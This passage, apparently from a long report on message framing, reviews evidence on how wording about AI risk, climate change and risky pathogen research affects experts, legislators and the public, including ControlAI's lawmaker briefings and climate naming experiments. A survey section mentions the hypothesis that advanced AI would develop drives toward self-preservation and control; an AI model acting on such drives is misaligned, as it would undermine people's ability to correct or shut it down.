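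The sample was too small to show that the passages had no effect. Field does not say how many people read each one, but only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. The smallest difference between two passages that the study could reliably detect after the reading was therefore about

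2.8 × √(2/22) × 1.19 ≈ 1.0 point,

which is the distance between "neutral" and "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the limit would fall to about 0.6 points. A passage that moved experts by half that amount would be impressive, but the study would have missed it about seven times in ten.

The 24 experts who dropped out could also have distorted the comparison. If a frightening passage annoyed sceptics so much that they closed the survey, the answers of those who stayed would make the passage look more persuasive than it was.

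One expert complained that the author extrapolated naively from a graph, and another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A milder name for the risk would not answer these objections, which are about evidence. Field published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common such objections were.

The survey also found that little of the safety field's vocabulary had reached other AI researchers. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard the term or did not know what it meant. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently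 advanced AI. Many experts evidently accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name, so writers addressing them would do better to explain the idea than to use the term.

Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. The sample's roughly ten safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more concerned than the others, may explain part of the correlation.

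Experts' apparent scepticism also depends on the question asked. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### Emails to American state legislators

The best experiment on politicians measured what they did with an email. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

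Some emails told a story about, for example, the growing competition between the United States and China, or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Each of these emails emphasised either economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones. The control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

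The stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. Legislators were as interested in the social and ethical emails as in the economic ones, whatever their party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

This evidence is strong in some respects, because the legislators did not know they were in an experiment and the study did not depend on their agreeing to answer a survey, which few politicians do. By comparison, Jacobson and colleagues had survey answers from 129 state legislators. The result also contradicts the common assumption that politicians will pay attention to AI only if it is presented as a matter of growth or national power.

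The 30% figure is a relative increase, so its practical importance depends on how many legislators engaged with the control email. If 10% did, the stories would have raised engagement to 13%, or three more legislators in every hundred. Some of the increase may also have come from mentioning AI at all, rather than from telling a story, because the control email contained nothing about AI.

The finding that stories and expert information worked equally well is less certain than it sounds. Suppose that about 13% of legislators responded to each approach and that each approach was used in two of the six emails, which would be about 2,400 legislators. The smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect would then be

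2.8 × √(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 2,400) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

That is almost as large as the three-point effect of the stories in this example. One approach could have been noticeably better without the experiment detecting it.

Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but clicks only show interest. Someone may open a fact sheet to argue with it, and the person who opens it may be an assistant rather than the legislator. The experiment did not measure whether legislators changed their opinions, sponsored a bill or voted differently. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A story about AI might similarly attract a legislator's attention but make them less likely to vote for the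 policy.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and its published examples concern geopolitical rivalry and a wrongful arrest. It therefore does not show how a legislator would respond to an email with "extinction" in the subject line.

### Briefing British lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI has used the word with far more politicians than anyone else has reported. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all with parliamentarians in person and not just their staff. Of the sample, 42% were in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked them to support a short statement, which begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs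 have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Before the campaign began in earnest, ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staff members, who all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had signed, including, according to ControlAI, the former AI minister Viscount Camrose. The prediction was wrong, much like the forecasts of the campaign professionals whom Broockman, Kalla and colleagues studied.

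The signatures are weaker evidence that lawmakers believe AI might cause extinction. The statement reports that experts have expressed this concern, but a signatory could doubt that they are right. The statement's own claim, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, is milder. It also says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, and calls for the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker might have signed for any of these reasons.

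*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, posted by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the number of signatories had reached 125 by May 2026. About 48.5% of lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Its two writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest.

The success rate of ControlAI's campaign does not measure the effect of its language, because nobody knows what the rate would have been if ControlAI had spoken of "catastrophic risk" or of faulty chatbots. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were probably also more receptive than those who ignored the invitation.

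The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. ControlAI won the support of 125 in 16 months, or about 20 months counting from the first briefings García Martínez describes, and it began with an unfamiliar issue and no contacts in Parliament. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs. The campaigns differed in subject, decade, staff and what they asked of politicians, so comparing them can't show whether talking about extinction helped.

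Other factors may explain the campaign's success. García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that growth accelerated after about 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. Many later signatories may therefore have been responding to people they trusted. At a success rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, which suggests that dozens of lawmakers signed without being won over in a meeting. García Martínez also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development with making the subject feel more urgent.

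García Martínez expected meetings with lawmakers to differ by party, but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more, such as training in computer science or experience of environmental policy. This fits the state legislators' similar responses across parties, although someone who wants to win over every party may not be the most neutral judge of such differences. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what he or she could do about the problem. García Martínez has since raised practical steps earlier in the conversation. The most successful messages in Diffusion's tests similarly combined a danger with a clear remedy.

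ControlAI could test its wording by showing each new lawmaker one of two statements at random, one with "extinction" and one with "catastrophe". But with 80 lawmakers per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more in the share who signed. There are too few parliamentarians to measure a small effect, and they talk to one another, so some would soon discover that there were two versions.

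Signing a general statement is also easier than supporting a particular law. The campaign has since moved on to seeking a ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted a bill to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill in September 2026, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

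The briefings may well have helped bring about the bill, since ControlAI wrote it. But American legislators introduced a bill with the same aim around the same time, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. So some British lawmakers would probably have become interested in a ban even without a briefing.

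### Renaming the safety institutes

Governments have also changed their vocabulary, and the two best-known cases both removed the word "safety". On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In announcing the change, it emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

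Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change. That was partly true. The institute had already been testing whether AI models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also continued to study how humans might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. Its work was therefore broader than the threats from hackers and criminals that the new name might suggest.

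The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The centre would be the government's main point of contact for AI companies, develop voluntary standards, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. It would also continue to test AI systems for dangers to national security, including biological and cyber risks.

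These changes make it impossible to measure the effect of the names alone. Suppose AI companies had cooperated more closely with the American centre after June 2025. They might have preferred its new name, welcomed its promise of light regulation or wanted to please a new president. More capable models could also have given both sides more to test. The British government renamed its institute a month after publishing a plan to use AI for economic growth, so any change in the institute's reputation could have come from the wider policy.

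Comparing countries that kept the old name with those that changed it would help only a little. Canada and Japan still had AI safety institutes when Britain and the United States renamed theirs, but they also had different governments, industries and relations with the leading companies. Politicians also chose the names to match what they wanted the institutes to do, or at least to be seen doing, so the renamings are good evidence of what they thought "safety" had come to suggest but poor evidence of how anyone responded to its removal.

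### Summits on safety, action and impact

The international AI summits changed their names as well, and each host also set a new agenda.

| Summit | Place and date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced AI |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
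| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic and social development, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes |

Summits did not always drop the subject of safety when they dropped the word from their titles. At the Seoul summit, which had dropped "Safety" from its title, 16 companies announced their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

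The change in Paris was more substantial. France wanted to attract investment and discuss a wider range of subjects, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Vance would probably have said much the same under the old title, because his government's policy had changed. India, the next host, had its own reasons to emphasise development and access to AI, and a different title would not have given France or India the same priorities as Britain.

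The word "safety" returned on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported that month. The signatories included Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France, which had chosen "Action" for its summit 21 months earlier. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The alarm in September had made the dangers of AI more prominent, which may explain why "safety" was attractive again.

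The word "safety" in the title of the Paris Call may not be why the United States did not sign it. The United States had already refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, whose title contained the words "inclusive and sustainable" but not "safety".

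## Climate change: "global warming", "crisis" and messages of doom

Researchers have been testing terms for climate change for more than fifteen years, on far more people than have rated names for AI risk. Scientists warn that both climate change and AI could do enormous harm, mostly in the future, and the remedies for both would cost powerful industries money. But most people already had an opinion about climate change when researchers ran these experiments. Fewer have a settled opinion about AI, so a new name for AI risk could have more influence than one for climate change.

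### Luntz's memo

In 2002, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising his party to say "conservation" instead of "preservation" and "climate change" instead of "global warming". The passage appears in Skeptical Science's *Climate Change*. Luntz thought "climate change" was "less frightening", while "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations". As evidence, he cited a focus group participant who thought climate change "sounds like you're going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale".

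The memo implied that people who hear the milder name will worry less and demand less action. One person's joke makes that prediction worth testing but doesn't show whether it is true.

The White House seems to have taken the advice. President Bush used "global warming" often in his speeches in 2001 and almost never in 2002, according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. This is evidence about what speechwriters believed, but it doesn't show how audiences reacted. Any change in public concern after 2002 could have had many other causes.

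Scientists were already using the milder term, "climate change", when Luntz promoted it. Scientific papers discussed "climate change" or "climatic change" from the 1950s onwards, and the term has been part of the name of the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, since 1988. Some people mistakenly credit Luntz with inventing it. For example, Young (2025), in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, writes that an adviser to Bush coined the term in 2002.

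Conservatives did not stick to Luntz's term, "climate change". Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, counted pages on the websites of 26 American think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative think tanks used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while ten of the 14 liberal ones did the opposite. The researchers suggest that "global warming" is easier to discredit, since any cold day seems to contradict it. Conservatives therefore had a plausible reason to use either term. "Climate change" might make the public less afraid, as Luntz wanted, while "global warming" might make it less convinced.

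### Belief in "global warming" and "climate change"

The same paper reports the best-known experiment on the two names. Between April and June 2009, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz surveyed 2,267 American adults in an online panel. Half gave their opinion on the idea that temperatures worldwide might have been "going up" for a century, sometimes called "global warming". For the other half, the question used "changing" and "climate change" instead. People answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three answers as belief.

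Of respondents asked about "climate change", 74.0% believed it was happening, compared with 67.7% of those asked about "global warming". Republicans accounted for most of this difference. Among them, belief was 60.2% for "climate change" and 44.0% for "global warming", while among Democrats it was about 86% or 87% for both terms. The gap between the parties was 26.2 points for "climate change" and 42.9 points for "global warming". The effect of the wording differed between Republicans and Democrats by nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

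But the two versions differed in more than the name, because "going up" is a stronger claim than "changing". A Republican who thought that the planet had warmed and then cooled could reject "going up" and accept "changing", regardless of which name the question used.

*Questionnaire design effects in climate change surveys* (Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz, 2015) reports a similar result from a 2012 survey of 1,067 Republicans and 974 Democrats that used the same wording. A third survey, of about 1,450 Americans in October 2016, left out the references to temperature and asked only whether people believed that "global warming" or "climate change" was really happening. Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance* describes this study, which Schuldt also worked on.

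The table shows the share of each party who believed in the phenomenon under each name.

| Survey | Republicans, "climate change" | Republicans, "global warming" | Democrats, "climate change" | Democrats, "global warming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 60.2% | 44.0% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| 2012 | 59.1% | 46.2% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| 2016 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Of the three surveys, only the one in 2016 varied the name and nothing else. It found a gap of 8.9 points among Republicans, about half the gap in 2009. Removing the words about temperature may be part of the reason the gap was smaller, but the 2016 survey also offered simpler answers ("yes, definitely", "yes, somewhat" and "no"), and opinions had changed since 2009. About 320 Republicans read each name, so the true effect could have been anywhere from two to 16 points.

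Schuldt told Lab Manager that people who say global warming isn't happening may partly be expressing opposition to new regulations. If so, the wording affected what some Republicans were willing to tell a pollster more than whether they believed the planet was warming.

Wording that increased belief did not reliably increase support for policy. In the 2012 survey, 71.9% of people wanted the government to regulate greenhouse gases to reduce "climate change", compared with 69.1% for "global warming". The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage for "global warming" to a seven-point advantage for "climate change".

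The result varied with the order of the questions. When the policy question came straight after the question about belief, 60.6% of Republicans supported regulation to reduce "climate change" and 50.8% to reduce "global warming". When a question about scientists' views came between the two, the figures were 54.2% and 58.9%, and the difference was no longer significant. Perhaps Republicans who had just denied that global warming existed felt they had to oppose a policy against it. Schuldt and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because they ran several such tests and it only just reached significance.

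### How serious the problem sounds

Luntz's prediction was about fear, so asking people how serious the problem is tests the prediction more directly than asking whether the problem exists. Villar and Krosnick (2011) randomly assigned more than 3,000 American adults to rate how serious a problem "global warming", "climate change" or "global climate change" would be if nobody did anything to reduce it. On average, respondents rated all three equally serious.

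Republicans rated "climate change" as slightly more serious than "global warming", and Democrats did the reverse. If these differences were real, Luntz's advice to say "climate change" would have made Democrats slightly less concerned and his own party's voters slightly more concerned.

Villar and Krosnick also used a survey that asked more than 30,000 people in 31 European countries to pick the world's most serious problem from a list. 63.5% picked "climate change" when the list used that term, and 62.3% picked "global warming" when it used that one. The 1.2-point difference was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but it would hardly matter to a campaign.

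Two American studies from 2014 reached different results. In *Global Warming or Climate Change*, Dunlap reports an experiment in Gallup's April poll. Of the people asked about "global warming", 51% called it a crisis or a major problem that would become one, compared with 48% of those asked about "climate change". The difference was not significant. Republicans reacted almost identically to the two terms (31% for "global warming" and 28% for "climate change"), while Democrats found "global warming" somewhat more alarming (71% and 65%). The gap between the parties was 40 points for "global warming" and 37 for "climate change".

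A national experiment from January of that year found larger differences and is the best evidence for Luntz's hunch. According to the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs Climate Change* (2014), "global warming" was associated with stronger emotional engagement and more support for personal and national action. Hope (2014) notes in *Does evidence suggest the words "global warming" make people care more* that, within two weeks, one publication had reported that the name made no difference and another that people cared more about "global warming", each with a poll to support it.

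Republicans tend to respond differently to the two terms when researchers ask whether the problem exists, but the gap shrinks when they ask how serious it is. One explanation is that people understand the terms differently. When Whitmarsh surveyed 589 people in southern England, 30.1% of those asked about "global warming" mentioned rising temperatures, compared with 16.2% of those asked about "climate change". Respondents also associated "global warming" with human causes more often. Some Republicans may therefore have accepted "climate change" because they took it to mean natural variation, which would not call for legislation.

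The same could happen with AI. More people might agree that it poses a "global catastrophic risk" than an "existential risk", but some of them could be thinking of a large cyberattack and would not necessarily support a campaign to prevent human extinction.

### Why the party gap shrank

By 2020, the effect on belief seemed to have gone. In a preregistered study, *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, Soutter and Mõttus (2020) repeated the 2009 procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change" more than "global warming"* (2020) reports that 88.8% believed in "climate change" and 88.0% in "global warming". The choice of name made no significant difference in any of the three countries, or among conservatives.

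With about 2,850 people per version, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the data rule out the original gap of 6.3 points for a sample like this one. The questions kept the original wording, so the versions differed in both the term and the verb ("going up" or "changing"), but even these two differences together were no longer enough to change the answers.

The high level of belief probably explains part of the change, because a better name can't raise belief much when 88% of people already give the same answer. It can't explain all of the change, since belief was still lower among conservatives than among liberals in all three countries.

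The Psychologist suggests another explanation, that people hold their opinions more tightly once an issue becomes political. This may be true in general, but it fits the history poorly, because the parties were already 43 points apart on "global warming" in 2009, and Republicans were the ones whose answers depended on the term used. A simpler explanation is that after hearing both terms for another decade, people had come to treat them as synonyms.

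*Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020), a replication, supports part of that explanation. It also found that the choice of term made no difference to whether Americans believed in the phenomenon. But people still attributed "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming", so the two terms had not become complete synonyms.

*Global warming vs. climate change frames* (Stefkovics and Zenovitz, 2023) reports a 2021 European experiment that put four questions to about 30,000 people by telephone in 30 countries. Belief was significantly higher in the "climate change" group, and left-wing and right-wing voters reacted alike. But the difference can't be attributed to the two terms alone, because the belief question did not contain the words "global warming" and asked the two groups about different facts. One group heard that the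 Earth's temperature had increased and said whether it had. The other heard that the climate was changing because of rising temperatures and said whether the climate was changing.

The other three questions changed only the name. The change had no effect on how worried people were or whether they blamed human activity. People expected slightly less harm from "climate change" than from "global warming", as Luntz would have predicted, but this difference was significant in one type of analysis and not in another.

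Wording can affect answers in climate surveys, but changing one word usually has little effect. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021) examined 110 experiments on question wording and order, conducted with random samples of American adults between 2012 and 2018. Of 144 tests, 31 gave statistically significant results, compared with about seven expected by chance. After correction for the number of tests, between 7% and 9% remained significant.

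For AI, the climate experiments are a warning against relying on a single early result. In the 2011 paper, the gap between the parties was 17 points smaller with "climate change" than with "global warming", but within about a decade a direct replication no longer found that difference. A name for AI risk that appeals to Republicans while it is unfamiliar might likewise lose its appeal once they learn that it refers to the same problem.

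### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Climate activists later tried the opposite of Luntz's strategy and sought a name that would frighten people more. In 2019, the Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change", which it considered too passive and gentle. According to Grist, one report found that "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018.

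In a 2013 study that Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz describe, 225 American undergraduates read a news article that used one of four names for climate change. Those who read "climate crisis" were the least concerned, and those who read "climate disruption" were the most concerned. About 56 students saw each name, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the ranking is uncertain. A 2020 study in Taiwan found that "climate crisis" backfired among people with conservative views.

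In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) ran a larger and more realistic test. They showed 2,333 people invented tweets in the style of the Associated Press, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. The tweets used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and covered the effects of climate change, actions to limit it, or both. The experiment varied the term and the subject separately, which few studies of AI messages have done.

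The name had no detectable effect on fear, hope, support for climate policies, intention to take political action, or belief that people could solve the problem together. With nearly 800 people per name, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. The only drawback was that "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021).

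The content of the tweets mattered more. New Statesman (2021) reports that news about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that anyone could do something about it. News about action tended to make them hopeful. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared humanlike language about AI with a packet of alarming articles, though Feldman and Hart made their comparison within a single randomised experiment.

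The experiment could not measure the effect of reading "emergency" every day for years. Such exposure might gradually persuade people that the problem is urgent, or make them stop noticing the word. Feldman told Grist that people may already be lumping the terms together.

Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, tested five terms on 5,137 Americans. About 70% were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", 65% about "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice", according to National Observer (2024). The researchers found no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent. Willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat varied less between terms than concern did, but was also lowest for "climate justice".

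With about 1,000 people per name, chance alone could readily produce a loss almost as large as the five points for "crisis". The much larger loss for "climate justice" is real, but it partly reflects the term's different meaning. Climate justice is about who suffers from climate change and who should pay for it, and someone can worry about floods without worrying about that.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues recommend familiar terms, partly because people who didn't know a term tended to express less concern. The researchers randomly assigned the terms but not people's familiarity with them. People who follow climate news probably know more of the terms and also care more about climate change, so teaching everyone the phrase "climate emergency" might not raise concern. Still, unfamiliarity is a plausible handicap for "existential risk". Many people in Rethink Priorities' study gave a neutral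 answer when they saw only that name.

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the widest comparison of names for climate change, also found no better one. It tested ten terms, including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "global boiling", in two experiments with 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. Overall, 74% of people in the first experiment and 57% in the second were willing to act on climate change, and the term used made no difference. Young reports that in the second experiment it also had no effect on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes.

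That second experiment had 1,601 participants, or fewer than 200 per term, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. It is weak evidence on its own, but more persuasive as the latest of several studies that looked for a benefit from stronger words and didn't find one. Unlike someone who sees "global boiling" in a headline, participants also read a definition along with the term, which may have made the term itself less important.

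Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), written as wildfires burned around Los Angeles, defends "crisis" on other grounds, arguing that the choice of word matters even if it doesn't inspire anyone to act. None of these experiments contradicts that. If "crisis" is accurate and has little downside, a journalist can reasonably use it, and someone who thinks "extinction" accurately describes what AI might cause could make the same argument. But the climate studies don't show how large the downside of "extinction" would be, because it is a far more specific claim than "crisis".

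### "Tax" and "offset"

Changing the name of a climate charge, rather than the name of the danger, did affect people's choices. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which cost more because its price included a charge for the carbon dioxide it produced. The charge was called a "carbon tax" for some people and a "carbon offset" for others. Republicans and Independents were less willing to choose the more expensive option when the charge was called a tax. The label made no difference to Democrats.

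The researchers explain this with query theory, which holds that people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they should buy something and why they shouldn't. The first question tends to produce more reasons than later ones, because the reasons that come to mind first make it harder to think of others. When participants listed their thoughts, the researchers found that "tax" led Republicans to think of objections earlier, while "offset" let them begin with the benefits.

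This effect is much clearer than any that "crisis" has produced, for two reasons. American conservatives had opposed taxes for decades, so they already had an argument against anything called a "tax", while "crisis" isn't associated with either party. Participants were also choosing whether to pay, so they could act on an objection to paying, whereas answering a survey question about concern requires no sacrifice.

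But "tax" and "offset" don't mean quite the same thing. A tax is compulsory and goes to the government, while people usually buy offsets voluntarily to cancel out their own emissions. The experimenters kept the price and purpose of the charge the same, but participants could still have expected the government to waste a tax. The word "tax" also doesn't always put people off. Villar and Krosnick found that Americans were no less likely to support climate legislation when they read that it would lead to "higher taxes" instead of "higher prices".

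For AI, the comparison suggests that advocates may be putting too much effort into what to call the risk. Policy words such as "licence", "liability", "moratorium" and "regulation" could affect conservatives' support more, since they belong to older political arguments. In Engagious' dial tests, conservatives accepted specific measures but disliked "more regulation", which fits this pattern.

### What doom messages do to belief and action

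Naming experiments change a word or two, but a trial in 63 countries tested whole messages. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to a control group or to one of 11 interventions that experts had proposed. One intervention, which the researchers describe as "doom and gloom", presented the terrible consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions. In others, people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation or considered how climate change would affect them personally.

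The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task. They had real trees planted in return for completed pages.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing to a future generation | 2.6% |
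| Sharing information | Negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | None |

The doom message was by far the best at getting people to share information. Other interventions did more to strengthen belief and support for policies, and the doom message reduced the number of trees that people earned by doing a boring task. Several other interventions also reduced that number, so the gloomy content may not fully explain the drop. People who have just read or written something demanding may have less patience for such a task.

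A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would choose doom messages, which might be a poor choice if it needed volunteers. The trial had roughly 5,000 people in each group, enough to detect effects that most AI experiments would miss, but it found only small effects on belief and policy support. The gains came mainly from people who weren't sceptical about climate change to begin with.

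Luntz reached a similar view of fear from the other side of the debate. By 2019 he accepted that climate change was real, and he advised Senate Democrats on how to win support for dealing with it. "Frightening people is easy, but it paralyzes them," he told them, according to *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019). He wanted them to drop the most extreme language and talk about the benefits of acting. The fall in tree planting fits his warning, but the rise in sharing doesn't, because paralysed people would not post more. His 2002 memo had rested on a focus group, and he offered no experiment to support this warning either.

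Messages of doom about AI may work differently from those about climate change. In the experiment by Johanna, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause more than the hopeful one did. Many people in 2024 had already read hundreds of warnings about the climate and had little to learn from another, but a first warning about AI gives readers new information. Climate action also requires people to give something up, whereas most people would not have to do anything for a pause in AI development.

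### The claim about "ban" and "standards"

One figure used in the AI debate may come from climate research without being identified as such. SafeToSay, a website on how to word messages about AI governance, warns that "ban" language lowers support by 9 to 20 points compared with "standards". It attributes this to research on more than 60,000 participants but doesn't name a study.

The most likely source is the Potential Energy Coalition, a nonprofit that tests climate messages. Its 2023 report, *Later Is Too Late*, drew on surveys of nearly 60,000 people in 23 countries and advised campaigners not to present climate policies as bans, mandates or phase-outs. The report's subject and sample size match, but SafeToSay does not cite it, so the link is only probable. The 63-country trial was about the same size, but it did not compare "ban" with "standards".

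If this is the origin, the figure describes how people react to climate policies, such as rules on petrol cars and gas boilers, which many people own and would have to replace. Hardly anyone owns an advanced AI system, so a ban on building one would take nothing away from most voters. The penalty for "ban" could be smaller for AI, or the word could even increase support among people who want a firm response. Advocates should not quote 9 to 20 points as a finding about AI.

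SafeToSay's own example also changes the policy along with the wording. The original message calls for a ban on AI companies' political spending, while the rewritten one calls for safety standards for AI. Someone could easily support one and oppose the other. Many voters made a similar distinction when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between standards and a ban on more powerful systems.

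A fair test would describe the same rule in two ways. Half the participants would read about "a ban on releasing AI systems that fail a safety test", and the other half about "a standard requiring AI systems to pass a safety test before release". About 500 people per version would be enough to reliably detect a loss of nine points, so a campaign could run this test itself at little cost.

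## Biosecurity: "gain-of-function" research and the names of diseases

Since 2012 the American government has used five terms for risky research on viruses and bacteria. Unlike the competing names for climate change, which all refer to the same phenomenon, each of these terms has had its own definition and rules. The same experiment could therefore be unregulated under one term and ineligible for federal money under another.

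### Routine work and risky experiments

A "gain of function" is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for American legislators. Such changes happen all the time in nature, and scientists also make them on purpose. Under this definition, gain-of-function research includes engineering bacteria to produce human insulin and adapting a flu virus to grow well in eggs for use in a vaccine.

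The controversy is about the few experiments that could make a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) deadlier or more contagious. Supporters argue that viruses will mutate anyway, so learning which mutations matter helps governments prepare vaccines. Critics reply that an accident or a theft could start a pandemic, and that safer methods could provide many of the same benefits. These arguments are hard to weigh because there is little public data on laboratory accidents.

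The term entered public debate in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 bird flu, which was then killing an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it. Akst explains in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two research groups made the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research. Many people therefore first heard this very general term applied to one of its most alarming examples.

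### Five terms and their rules

The table shows what each official term covered and what depended on it.

| Date | Official term | What it covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual use research of concern | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, if someone could misuse the results | Regular federal review |
| October 2014 | Gain-of-function research | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals | No new federal funding |
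| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Creating, transferring or using enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Review before funding |
| May 2024 | Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, alongside a wider category of dual use research | Four outcomes for possible pandemic pathogens, and nine for other listed agents | Review by institutions and funders |
| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Seven outcomes for any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant | Federal funding suspended |
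| July 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | The same outcomes, defined more broadly | Federal funding prohibited |

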